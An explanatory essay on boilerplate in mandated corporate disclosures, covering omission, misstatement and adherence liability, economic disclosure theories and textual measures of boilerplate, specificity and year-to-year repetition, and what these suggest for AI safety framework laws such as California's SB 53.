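# Boilerplate in mandated corporate disclosures and what it suggests for AI safety framework laws

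## Mandated disclosure, liability and the question for AI frameworks

Mandated corporate disclosure is regulation that requires a company to publish information about itself. Sometimes the company must report a figure, such as its revenue, but often it must write prose. For instance, most companies with shares listed in the United States must explain each year, under the caption "Risk Factors", what makes an investment in them speculative or risky. The company's managers and lawyers choose the risks and the wording. If the disclosure is false or omits something it should contain, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can bring a case, and in many circumstances shareholders can sue.

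*California SB 53* (2025) put the largest AI developers in a similar position in September 2025. It requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted related rules. All of these laws depend on texts that the regulated companies write, and older disclosure regimes have a reputation for producing boilerplate, wording so common across companies that readers learn little from it about the one using it. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree on whether liability for the text causes boilerplate or helps to prevent it.

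### Who reads the text, and who can act on it

A disclosure mandate serves people who know less than the company does. *Dynamic Disclosure*, a Texas Law Review article on environmental and social reporting, lists the usual aims as narrowing the information gap between managers and outsiders, making markets more efficient and supporting compliance with other laws. It also stresses accountability. When a company has to describe an activity publicly, outsiders can hold it to that description, and the company may change the activity before reporting it.

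Investors read a company's risk section to decide whether to buy, and regulators check whether it covers what the rule requires. Plaintiffs' lawyers tend to read it later, after an accident or a fall in the share price, looking for a sentence that events have contradicted.

Their powers differ too. The SEC reviews filings and can sue over them. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports 583 SEC enforcement actions and $8.2 billion in financial remedies for fiscal year 2024, though those figures cover far more than risk sections. Private investors can bring class actions. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by three partners at the law firm Cooley, cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, up 129 percent on 2023. Courts then decide what the words meant to a reasonable reader, and they dismiss claims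 based on puffery, which means statements too vague or aspirational for anyone to rely on.

### Omission, misstatement and adherence

Omission liability is liability for leaving out something the law required, or something a reader needed to avoid being misled by the rest. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 percent.

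An investor sued, arguing that an SEC rule required Macquarie to disclose known trends of this kind. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that breaking such a duty does not by itself let investors sue under the SEC's general antifraud rule. They must identify a half-truth, a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. The SEC can still pursue a company for the omission alone. A separate statute also makes a company liable for omitting required facts from a registration statement, the document it files when it offers securities to the public, so the same omission can carry more legal risk there than in another filing.

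Misstatement liability is liability for saying something false or misleading, and a technical term can expose a company to it where a looser one does not. Pao and his co-authors use the case of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, whose executives had called its vehicles both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". After a Cruise car struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her roughly 20 feet, investors sued. The court dismissed the claims over "fully driverless", which it took to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the claims over "Level 4" go ahead because an engineering standard defines that term, which gave the court something to measure the cars against. The March 2025 ruling decided only whether the suit could continue, not whether anyone had lied.

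Adherence liability arises when a company fails to do what its own published text says it does. If a retailer promises in its privacy policy never to sell customers' addresses and sells them a year later, the sale creates the liability, even if the policy was accurate when it was published. SB 53 makes this kind of duty statutory. If a developer promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release and then releases a model without one, it has broken the law even if it never says anything untrue about the test. Ordinary risk factors carry little exposure of this sort, since a warning that a factory might flood is not a promise, but frameworks consist largely of promises.

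### Materiality

Securities law punishes an omission or error only if the fact at issue is material. The leading test of materiality comes from the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC and placed five nominees on its board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of all its assets to National. One shareholder complained that the joint proxy statement, the document soliciting votes, left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC and how favorable the terms were.

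The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court set a stricter test, requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. In cases about buying and selling shares, courts apply the same test to a reasonable investor.

Justice Thurgood Marshall justified the higher threshold by warning that if it were too low, managers who feared liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Regulators still rely on this prediction. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* invoked it in January 2026, when Atkins, as SEC chairman, ordered a review of the rules that include the duty to disclose risk factors. He thinks those rules now produce a great deal of plainly immaterial information as well as material information.

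SB 53 borrows the concept of materiality by banning "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. Its definitions do not include "materially", and the reader such a statement might mislead could be a legislator, a customer or someone who lives near a laboratory rather than an investor.

### Longer, vaguer, less informative

Complaints about boilerplate usually mix up three changes in a text, which can become longer, less specific or less informative. Specificity is how much the text names particular people, places, dates, amounts, tests or thresholds, and informativeness is how far it changes what readers know. Suppose a manufacturer's only factory stands beside a river, and its risk section gives the town and the dates of the last two floods. If the company adds three pages of river levels going back to 1950, the text becomes longer but no less specific. If its lawyers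 replace the passage with "natural disasters could disrupt our operations", the text becomes vaguer and shorter. If the original passage instead stays unchanged for ten years, by which time every analyst who follows the company knows about the river, its length and specificity are the same but its informativeness has fallen to almost nothing.

Longer disclosures can also be an improvement if the added pages tell readers something new. The avalanche of trivial information that Justice Marshall warned about could consist entirely of exact names and dates, because specific details can still be trivial.

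Officials who object to boilerplate often object to different things. In December 2024 Cicely LaMothe, a senior SEC official, urged companies to avoid boilerplate about AI and give details tailored to their own business, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Warns Companies Against ‘Boilerplate’ Disclosures on AI* (2024). Her complaint was about vagueness, and tailored details tend to take more words. Atkins's complaint is mostly about volume. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) targeted poor readability, repetition and immaterial content. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, the agency said it expected its new risk-factor rule to bring more tailored text, fewer generic risks and perhaps shorter sections. A strict page limit, however, would reduce length but could easily make disclosures vaguer.

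### What a frontier AI framework is

California law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such document in September 2023, before the law existed, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and describe these documents as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

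Under the original idea for AI safety frameworks, a developer named a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and stated which protections it would need before a model reached that level. The first version of Anthropic's framework also committed the company to pause if the protections were not ready, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026. Most frameworks also contain administrative provisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists several in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including a timetable for testing, some form of internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

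Outsiders can check some commitments in these documents more easily than others, and this sometimes varies within a single paragraph. In the version of its Preparedness Framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing performed for major deployments, and a reader can see whether it has. It also promises to publish any other context that was "decisive" in the decision to release, but only OpenAI knows what was decisive. The same passage lets the company redact or summarize where necessary.

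Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached its ninth version in July 2026, as voluntary. Williams and Freund note that the company has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. Presumably Anthropic is legally required to comply only with the second document, but California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would cover both.

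### Why the corporate record comes into it

The AI laws are too new to have much of a record, and New York's takes effect only on January 1, 2027. But companies have been writing mandated disclosures for decades, and researchers have measured the results. That evidence is relevant because the AI laws depend heavily on the quality of what companies write. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the statute has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments and no standard for how good those commitments must be. If that is right, a framework full of generic sentences could satisfy the law while telling the public very little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) questions more broadly whether regulation centered on disclosure is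 adequate for catastrophic risk. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about disclosure, crediting financial disclosure standards with building robust securities markets and calling for something comparable for AI.

Five regimes supply most of that evidence. Risk-factor sections, compulsory in US annual reports since 2005, describe what could go wrong with a business. Safe harbors for forward-looking statements protect a company from lawsuits over its forecasts if it meets conditions such as attaching meaningful warnings. Privacy policies explain what a company does with people's data, and the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise in one as deception. Comply-or-explain rules let a listed company depart from a corporate governance code if it publishes its reasons. Climate-risk reports, which were voluntary at first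 and are now compulsory in some places, describe a company's exposure to climate change and its plans for dealing with it.

### Two expectations

Pessimists expect that companies held accountable for what they say will switch to language that commits them to nothing. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* expresses a mild form of this concern, that reporting under SB 53 may become "a mere administrative formality". A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, made a stronger claim, that the ban on materially false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that the law also requires companies to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, so they cannot stay completely silent. The first partly agreed but said the incentive remains wherever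 speech is optional, such as in podcasts and blog posts. That seems correct, so the law could affect required documents differently from everything else a company says.

On the optimistic view, liability makes people check before they publish. ZwillGen, a law firm, tells developers that they may need to update their existing safety protocols to be as specific as SB 53 requires, and that they must ensure rigorous compliance because misleading statements can now bring civil liability. Some evidence from inside a developer suggests that a published text can impose discipline. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that colleagues weighing a change to safeguards often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next public update.

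His evidence is limited because he works for the company and the pressure he describes came from publicity around a voluntary document, with no court involved. He also reports that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of certain thresholds, because declaring that a model had crossed them would have forced a costly pause. He does not think, however, that Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

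The two expectations are compatible, as the advice from Pao and colleagues shows. They tell AI companies to document the factual basis for every claim before making it. For public statements outside the compliance documents, they also recommend plain, nontechnical language that a court is less likely to measure against a legal or industry definition. A company that followed both recommendations would publish carefully checked statements that outsiders would find hard to test.

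## Why liability can make a text longer, vaguer or more precise

Advice to check every claim carefully and then word it loosely makes sense for a company that faces several kinds of liability at once. Each kind affects a different decision, such as whether to mention a topic, how specific to be about it or whether to promise anything.

### The drafter's choice

Companies that can be sued for leaving something out have a reason to add sentences. Suppose a lawyer can write a warning about a remote risk for $100, and the warning removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million claim. The warning saves the company $1,000 on average, so the lawyer includes it, and the same reasoning applies to the next two hundred remote risks. The time readers spend on those warnings doesn't affect the decision, because it costs the company nothing.

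*Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (McClane, 2019), a study of initial public offerings, reports that in the 1990s the SEC believed some securities lawyers had come to treat offering documents as insurance against liability. Investors find it harder to win a lawsuit over an event the company adequately disclosed, and the easiest text to add is text the SEC has already reviewed.

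Liability for omissions can also discourage a company from raising a subject it isn't required to discuss. Under the half-truth rule from the Macquarie case, a company that publishes two of its three test results is more exposed to investors' claims than one that publishes none.

Misstatement liability encourages companies to write sentences that nobody can show to be false. In the earlier example of the manufacturer whose only factory stands beside a river, a statement that the flood wall holds back six meters of water would be false if the wall failed at five. The manufacturer's lawyer could instead write "We take steps to protect our premises", which would be hard to prove false after almost any flood. The lawyer could also keep the figure and add conditions, which would make the passage longer and less definite. Hiring an engineer and publishing the findings is the only one of these options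 that gives readers a precise sentence they can rely on.

A company can check an exact statement about last year's inspections against its own records, so the statement carries little risk. A forecast can turn out to be wrong however carefully the company checks it. Misstatement liability should therefore lead companies to leave out more detail about the future than about the past.

Adherence liability encourages promises that are hard to break. "We will inspect the wall every March" binds future managers, whom the lawyer drafting it can't control. The lawyer may therefore prefer "periodically", even if everyone at the company intends to inspect every March. Alternatively, the company can keep the exact wording and set up a system to make sure the inspections happen.

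None of these liabilities does much to penalize vague words like "periodically". A penalty for inadequate content can, if the regulator has a standard for adequacy. A rule that requires the text to state the interval between inspections excludes "periodically", whereas a generic paragraph would satisfy a rule that only requires a section on flood protection.

### A model with numbers

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a company must choose between a specific commitment and a vague one. The specific version brings a benefit B, perhaps because customers trust it more. There is a chance p that the company breaks it, a chance d that someone detects the breach, and a penalty F if they do. The vague version brings no benefit, and there is a chance q that a regulator finds it inadequate and imposes a penalty G. On average, the company does better with the specific version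 if

B − pdF > −qG.

The model is only an illustration and the numbers are invented. Suppose p is 0.10, d is 0.5 and F is $1 million. The expected penalty for the specific commitment is 0.10 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $50,000. If B is $20,000, being specific has a net cost of $30,000, so the company will be specific only if being vague costs more than that.

| Chance a vague text is found inadequate (q) | Penalty (G) | Expected cost of vagueness (qG) | Company's choice |
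|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any amount | $0 | Vague |
| 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Vague |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | Specific |
| 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 | Vague |
| 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 | Specific |
| 100% | $25,000 | $25,000 | Vague |

In the last row, the regulator rejects every vague text, but the company still writes one because it would rather pay the fine than risk breaking a promise.

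Stricter policing of promises can make this worse. If inspectors raise d from 0.5 to 1, the expected penalty for the specific commitment doubles to $100,000. After subtracting the benefit, being specific now costs the company $80,000, and it chooses vagueness in every row. The same happens if the legislature doubles F instead.

But the company partly controls p. Suppose it can spend $10,000 on a compliance system that cuts the chance of a breach from 10 percent to 2 percent. Even with certain detection, the expected penalty falls to $20,000. After adding the cost of the system and subtracting the benefit, being specific costs only $10,000, and the company chooses it in every row except the first. This is the result optimists expect from liability, with the company keeping the exact promise and behaving better. It works when compliance is cheap. A company can arrange for an inspection every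 March much more easily than it can guarantee that hackers never get in.

The model leaves out wording between the two extremes, which lawyers can choose, and the possibility that a regulator might find a specific commitment inadequate too. A company that fears one ruinous judgment will be more cautious than these averages suggest. The model also takes B as given, though economists have several theories about how large it is and whether it is positive.

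### What readers infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which a company discloses everything without being forced to, a result economists call unraveling. Suppose four companies are worth $100 million, $80 million, $60 million and $40 million, and only their managers know which is which. If all four stay silent, investors value each at the average, $70 million. The top two gain by proving their worth, after which investors value the other two at $50 million each. The $60 million company then gains by disclosing too, and investors can infer that the silent company is worth $40 million.

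*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) introduces the problem of selective disclosure with an example. Company officers pitching a share offering show investors an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. A careful investor would wonder what the officers had chosen not to show.

Unraveling requires that companies can withhold information but cannot lie about it, that disclosure costs nothing, and that investors know every company has the information. If some companies might never have run the relevant test, a company with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Liability helps with the condition that companies cannot lie, since investors have more reason to believe a precise claim if lying about it is expensive. In the model above, F could therefore increase B as well as the cost of being specific.

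Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how costly disclosure stops the unraveling. His theory is usually called the proprietary-cost theory, because the cost often comes from giving rivals useful information. Suppose disclosure costs each of the four companies $15 million. The top two still disclose, but the $60 million company would be left with only $45 million if it did. It stays silent instead, because investors value it and the weakest company, which is also silent, at $50 million each. Investors can then no longer conclude that a silent company is the worst. In McClane's examples of such costs, a supplier might use a disclosure to negotiate higher prices, or competitors might learn that an industry is easy to enter.

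Both theories assume that readers can verify what a company discloses. Cheap talk is the term for statements that are free to make and hard for readers to check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey information when the speaker and the audience want different things, but only roughly.

Suppose an executive knows how safe a plant is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. Readers want an accurate estimate, but she wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high. If readers trusted exact figures, she would inflate them, and readers would learn to discount them. She can credibly tell them only whether safety is below or above 0.3, and they then estimate 0.15 or 0.65. If the plant is at exactly 0.3, she wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so she has no reason to misreport on either side of the cutoff. If she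 wanted to inflate their estimate by 0.25 or more, she could not credibly tell them anything about the plant's safety.

In this theory, disclosures are vague because readers wouldn't believe exact claims, not because companies fear a penalty. (Studies of climate reporting use "cheap talk" more loosely, often to mean imprecise commitments.) Liability can make exact claims credible, but only if a court or regulator can eventually check them.

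### Why companies copy each other

None of these theories explains why different companies use the same sentences. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, offer an explanation based on contracts. A term's past use creates what they call learning benefits: lawyers can draft it quickly, earlier users have found the errors, courts may have interpreted it, and investors recognize it. Network benefits come from its future use. If many other companies keep the term, more courts will rule on it and more lawyers and analysts will understand it.

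These benefits can keep a poor term in use. The term may have become obsolete, or it may have been a bad choice from the start. A term can also be good for most companies but wrong for a minority. A company that wrote a replacement would bear the cost, while later users would get much of the benefit.

The lawyer's own interests add to the problem. Clients can't easily judge a contract's quality when they receive it, so they judge the lawyer by how it turns out. A standard term usually has a narrower range of outcomes, so a cautious lawyer may choose it even if tailored wording would be better for the client on average. Kahan and Klausner say they don't know how common this is. But good legal advice doesn't seem to prevent it, since *The Strategy of Boilerplate* points out that sophisticated parties with able lawyers also rely heavily on traditional terms.

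Lawyers sometimes preserve wording they do not understand. McClane cites research on a government bond clause on the equal ranking of debts. The lawyers who regularly used the clause did not agree on what it meant, and it later contributed to Argentina's difficulties in restructuring its debt.

The argument for standard wording is weaker in disclosures than in contracts. Two companies may sensibly want the same rules for repaying a loan, but investors read disclosures partly to learn how companies differ. Still, lawyers have good reason to copy when a disclosure duty is new, because nobody knows yet what the regulator will accept and resembling everyone else may look safest. McClane suggests this is one reason copied text in offering documents increased from 2003, when companies were adjusting to many new requirements under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate reporting. His data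 cannot establish the cause.

### Boilerplate instead of investigation

McClane's main explanation is that boilerplate substitutes for producing information. When a company prepares an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, its lawyers usually begin the prospectus with passages from recent offerings by similar companies. They replace that language as they uncover facts about the client. Copied text left in the document may mean that nobody asked the relevant questions, or that the company preferred not to publish the answers. In either case, investors have to do more research themselves and expect a lower share price in return.

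McClane's opening example is the online furniture retailer Wayfair. Its prospectus described its competition by category, including furniture stores, department stores and online marketplaces, but didn't name Overstock.com, which had a similar business model. When analysts noticed several months later, Wayfair's shares fell more than 11 percent in a day. Investors sued, but the court dismissed the case. Half of Wayfair's risk factors contained language from other companies' recent offerings, compared with an average of 32 percent in McClane's data, yet its legal fees were no lower than those for similar deals. The company may have been hiding a threat, or its lawyers may have been in a hurry.

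McClane used software to compare the prospectuses from 2,751 US IPOs between 1996 and 2015. On average, a prospectus overlapped by about 47 percent with others from the same industry in the preceding year. An extra ten percentage points of overlap was associated with legal fees about $65,000 lower. He found no significant relationship between overlap and auditors' fees, the time needed to complete the deal or the number of amendments. More overlap also wasn't associated with fewer SEC comments, which is evidence against the idea that familiar language makes review easier, at least for documents as a whole.

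The apparent costs were much larger than the savings. Companies often sell IPO shares for less than the shares trade for on the first day, and economists treat a large gap as a sign that investors knew too little about the company. In the section where managers discuss the company's finances, ten more points of overlap was associated with a gap 5.1 to 6.2 percentage points larger. McClane estimates the loss at $5 million to $6 million for an average offering.

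The $65,000 saving in legal fees relates to copying throughout the prospectus, so it is slightly fairer to compare it with the whole-document estimate of 3.0 to 3.4 points. On his average deal of $106 million, that is a little over $3 million, still about 50 times the saving.

Copying was also associated with other signs of uncertainty. The bankers were more likely to revise the price during marketing when the risk section and the managers' discussion contained more copied text. More copying was also associated with wider gaps between buying and selling prices on the first day, which tended to narrow over the following weeks as information arrived from elsewhere. McClane found no clear relationship between copying in the description of the business and underpricing.

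Boilerplate doesn't seem to have protected companies from lawsuits either. In some sections, ten more points of overlap were associated with a 1.5 to 4 percentage point higher chance of a securities lawsuit within three years. But companies that expect lawsuits may use more boilerplate, and they might have been sued even more often without it. McClane controlled for industry, law firm, deal size and other factors. When he also compared matched groups of similar companies, the litigation result held for three individual sections but not for the prospectus as a whole. His evidence that boilerplate accompanies poor information is stronger than his evidence that boilerplate causes it.

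One reason companies copy despite the high cost, according to McClane, is that their advisers don't bear that cost. A bank typically earns a 7 percent commission on an IPO, so it loses only $700,000 when it underprices an offering by $10 million. It can give the underpriced shares to favored clients, who may reward it with future business. It also has more defenses than the company does if investors sue. The simple model above assumes that a company chooses its own words and pays for the consequences, but in an IPO its advisers may choose the words.

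### What each theory predicts

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Omission liability | After a new duty or a prominent lawsuit, companies add warnings on the topic, even if they have little exposure to it. |
| Misstatement and adherence liability | When penalties rise, dates, figures and firm promises disappear from plans and forecasts more than from accounts of past events, unless companies improve their compliance. |
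| Penalty for inadequate content | Companies become more specific about the points the regulator checks, with little change elsewhere. |
| Unraveling | Companies with good results disclose them first, and readers think less of those that stay silent. |
| Proprietary costs | Companies leave out details that rivals could use, then publish them once they are out of date. |
| Cheap talk | Claims that nobody can check become less informative as the interests of companies and readers diverge. |
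| Standard terms | The same sentences spread among companies with shared advisers, outlast the circumstances that justified them, and change abruptly after a court ruling. |
| Substitute for investigation | Companies that investigate less copy more, and their readers stay uncertain until facts arrive from other sources. |

Most of these explanations can produce generic wording, so the timing of changes is better evidence of which one is right than the amount of generic wording. Suppose a legislature doubles the fine for broken promises. If companies then soften their promises but still describe last year's tests in detail, adherence liability is the likely cause. If the missing details are trade secrets that companies also left out before the change, proprietary costs explain more. If companies keep using last year's sentences, the drafters may not have considered the new fine at all.

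## Measuring boilerplate, specificity and year-to-year repetition

To find out whether companies soften their promises after a fine goes up, researchers need to measure softness in thousands of documents. Most use software that splits each filing into words and sentences, then counts features such as phrases other companies also use, names and dates, or wording kept from the year before. The counts are quick and repeatable, but researchers want to know whether readers learn anything from the filings, so they also need to test the counts against outside evidence.

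### Phrases that many companies share

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, developed an influential measure of boilerplate for a study of 87,608 English-language annual reports from companies in 42 countries. Their software lists every run of four consecutive words within a sentence. "Floods could disrupt our operations" contains two of these runs, "floods could disrupt our" and "could disrupt our operations". The software then works out what proportion of the reports from the same country contain each phrase. If at least 60 percent do, it flags any sentence with that phrase as potential boilerplate. The score is

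boilerplate = words in boilerplate sentences ÷ words in the whole document.

A 1,000-word report with four boilerplate sentences of 20 words each scores 80 ÷ 1,000, or 8 percent.

Some phrases are very common because they are ordinary English, such as "as a result of", or because regulations dictate them. Lang and Stice-Lawrence therefore excluded sentences containing phrases that appear in more than 80 percent of a country's reports. When they tried this on US filings, whose rules they knew well, it removed compulsory passages such as the report on internal controls. But the limit also means that lawyers' wording stops counting as boilerplate if it spreads from 75 percent of companies to 85 percent.

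Later studies used different cut-offs. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) counted four-word phrases in US annual reports that at least 75 percent of companies used in the same year. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (Aikawa and Yoshida, 2026) examined the risk sections of Japanese reports and followed earlier Japanese work by Ito and colleagues, which used eight-word phrases found in at least 30 percent of filings. Aikawa and Yoshida think the settings probably differ because software divides Japanese text, which has no spaces, into smaller units than English words.

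| Study | Phrase length | Share of documents or companies using the phrase | Typical boilerplate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and Stice-Lawrence | 4 words | 60% to 80% | 7% |
| Dyer and colleagues | 4 words | At least 75% | 29% |
| Aikawa and Yoshida | 8 words | At least 30% | 33% |

Boilerplate scores are useful mainly for comparing documents that researchers have scored in the same way. These two studies scored different kinds of documents, and the 2017 study set no upper limit on how common a phrase could be, so it may count some very common phrases that the 2014 study excluded. Their scores therefore don't show that American companies use four times as much boilerplate as companies elsewhere.

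A single common phrase also makes the whole sentence count as boilerplate. "A fire could have a material adverse effect on our Denver plant, which made 80 percent of our products in 2025" might count entirely as boilerplate, even though it gives investors a lot of information. Lang and Stice-Lawrence checked whether this affected their conclusions by exempting sentences that contained informative numbers, and the conclusions did not change.

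To validate their measure of boilerplate, Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared it with signs that investors were well informed. Companies with less boilerplate tended to have more analysts following them, more institutional investors and shares that were easier to trade. Boilerplate also fell, relative to a comparison group, at companies that had to adopt international accounting standards in 2005. Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared each company with itself over time and ran several other checks, but they call their measures exploratory and say it is difficult to infer causation.

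The same study treats another kind of similarity as a benefit, on the theory that investors find similar reports easier to compare. It scores how closely each company's vocabulary matches that of about 30 companies of similar size in the same industry. Companies whose reports resembled those of their US peers also tended to have more analysts covering them and shares that were easier to trade. Shared language is therefore not necessarily a defect, and McClane's measure of overlap between prospectuses in the same industry may pick up some useful common vocabulary along with the copying he criticizes.

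### Names, dates and numbers

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity with named-entity recognition, software that finds names and similar expressions in text. It looks for people, places, organizations, dates, times, amounts of money and percentages. Dyer and colleagues use the same approach and express the result per thousand words:

specificity = 1,000 × named entities ÷ words.

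Here are two invented sentences about the risk of flooding.

| Sentence | Words | Named entities | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Natural disasters could disrupt our operations and have a material adverse effect on our business." | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| "Floods in March 2018 and January 2024 closed our only factory, in Marietta, and cost us $6 million in repairs." | 20 | 4 | 200 |

The four entities are the two dates, the town and the repair bill. For comparison, the median US annual report in Dyer and colleagues' data has about 51 entities per thousand words. They also count informative numbers, which exclude dates and section numbers, and find about 18 per thousand words. The second sentence has one such number, the $6 million, which works out to 50 per thousand words.

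This kind of software would detect the difference between "department stores" and "Overstock.com", the competitor that Wayfair left out of its prospectus. But it can miss equally important details. "The flood wall holds back six meters of water" contains no entity from the seven categories, although an engineer could test the claim. Aikawa and Yoshida use a broader list that includes quantities, products and laws, and they divide the entity count by the number of content words instead of all words. Anyone scoring safety documents would need a similarly broad list, since technical thresholds are often neither dates nor sums of money.

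A text can also be full of names and commit the company to almost nothing. Suppose the manufacturer writes, "In March 2027, Jane Park will meet Acme Labs in Denver to discuss whether further tests may be appropriate." That sentence has four entities in 19 words and scores about 211, higher than the sentence about the floods. "We will close the factory whenever water reaches the wall" scores zero but is a much firmer promise. The entity count alone is therefore a poor guide for studying adherence liability. A researcher would also need to record who must do what, and under which conditions.

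Hope and colleagues validated their measure against the behavior of investors and analysts. When risk sections were more specific, the market reacted more strongly and analysts seemed better able to assess a company's underlying risk. This is fairly good evidence that the count captures something useful. But companies may also write more specifically when they have more important news, and some of the reaction would then be to the news rather than the wording.

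Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls the text. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports that more specific descriptions of what might cause a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. The effect was different when the text focused on the consequences. Specific details can therefore reassure readers or influence them in other ways, depending on the subject. A company could in principle use such details to make a serious risk feel manageable.

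### Repetition from one year to the next

Stickiness compares a company's document with its own previous version, so it doesn't require a large group of similar companies. Dyer and colleagues look for eight-word phrases that also appeared in the company's report the year before:

stickiness = words in sentences containing a repeated eight-word phrase ÷ words in the whole document.

The median company scored 67 percent. As with boilerplate, one phrase is enough to count the entire sentence, so a company could rewrite most of a long sentence and still have it counted as repeated. Aikawa and Yoshida avoid this by counting individual edits. Their software pairs each sentence with its closest match from the previous year and counts the characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It adds the full length of any unmatched sentence, divides the total by the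 combined length of both documents and subtracts the result from one. If two versions have 1,000 characters each and the company has replaced 100 of them, the score is 1 − 100 ÷ 2,000, or 0.95.

Another common method is cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two documents. If a and b are the counts of a given word in the first and second documents, then

cosine similarity = Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²),

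where Σ means adding up over all the words. Documents with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and documents with no words in common score 0.

Suppose a company writes "Floods could close our factory" one year and "Floods could close our warehouse" the next. Each sentence has five words, four of which appear in both, so their cosine similarity is 4 / (√5 × √5), or 0.80.

Suppose the second version is "Floods closed our factory" instead. Researchers often reduce words to their stems, so "closed" and "close" count as the same word. The sentences then share four words, and their similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √4), or about 0.89. By this measure, the text has changed less than when the company replaced "factory" with "warehouse", even though it now reports a disaster instead of warning of one. If the researcher also removes common words such as "could" and "our", as Lang and Stice-Lawrence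 do in their cross-company comparison, both versions reduce to the same three stems and their similarity is 1.

Brown and Tucker used cosine similarity in 2011 to measure how much companies changed the section in which managers discuss the year's finances. Their modification score starts from one minus the similarity, so a higher score means more new text. They also made two adjustments, which Lang and Stice-Lawrence describe. The first gives less weight to words that many documents contain, usually by multiplying each count by

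ln(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word).

In a collection of 1,000 filings, a word that appears in every filing gets a weight of ln(1), which is zero. A word that appears in ten filings gets ln(100), or about 4.6, so a rare word like "Marietta" affects the score far more than a common one like "business". Longer documents also look more alike because they are more likely to contain any given word, so Brown and Tucker removed the part of the score that length alone could explain.

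They found that share prices responded less to sections with fewer changes, according to Dyer and colleagues' summary. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* describes a later study, *Lazy Prices* by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, which used two decades of filings from 1995 to sort US companies by how much their reports changed and compare their later share returns. These studies help show that changes in wording carry information, at least on average.

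A repeated sentence isn't necessarily a bad one. If the factory is still in Marietta and the river still floods, the company has little reason to describe the risk differently. Repetition is more suspicious when the facts have changed, but none of these formulas uses information about those facts. A researcher studying stickiness would ideally compare it with a record of events, such as new factories or recent accidents.

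### Readability

The oldest of these measures is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised for general writing. It combines the length of sentences with the share of "complex" words, meaning words of three or more syllables:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words).

The Fog score is supposed to be the number of years of education someone needs to understand the text. In the table above, the generic warning has 15 words, and four of them (about 27 percent) are complex: "natural", "disasters", "operations" and "material". Its score is about 16.7. The specific sentence has 20 words, and only "factory" (5 percent) is complex if the count leaves out proper names, as Gunning's rules do. Its score is 0.4 × (20 + 5), or 10.

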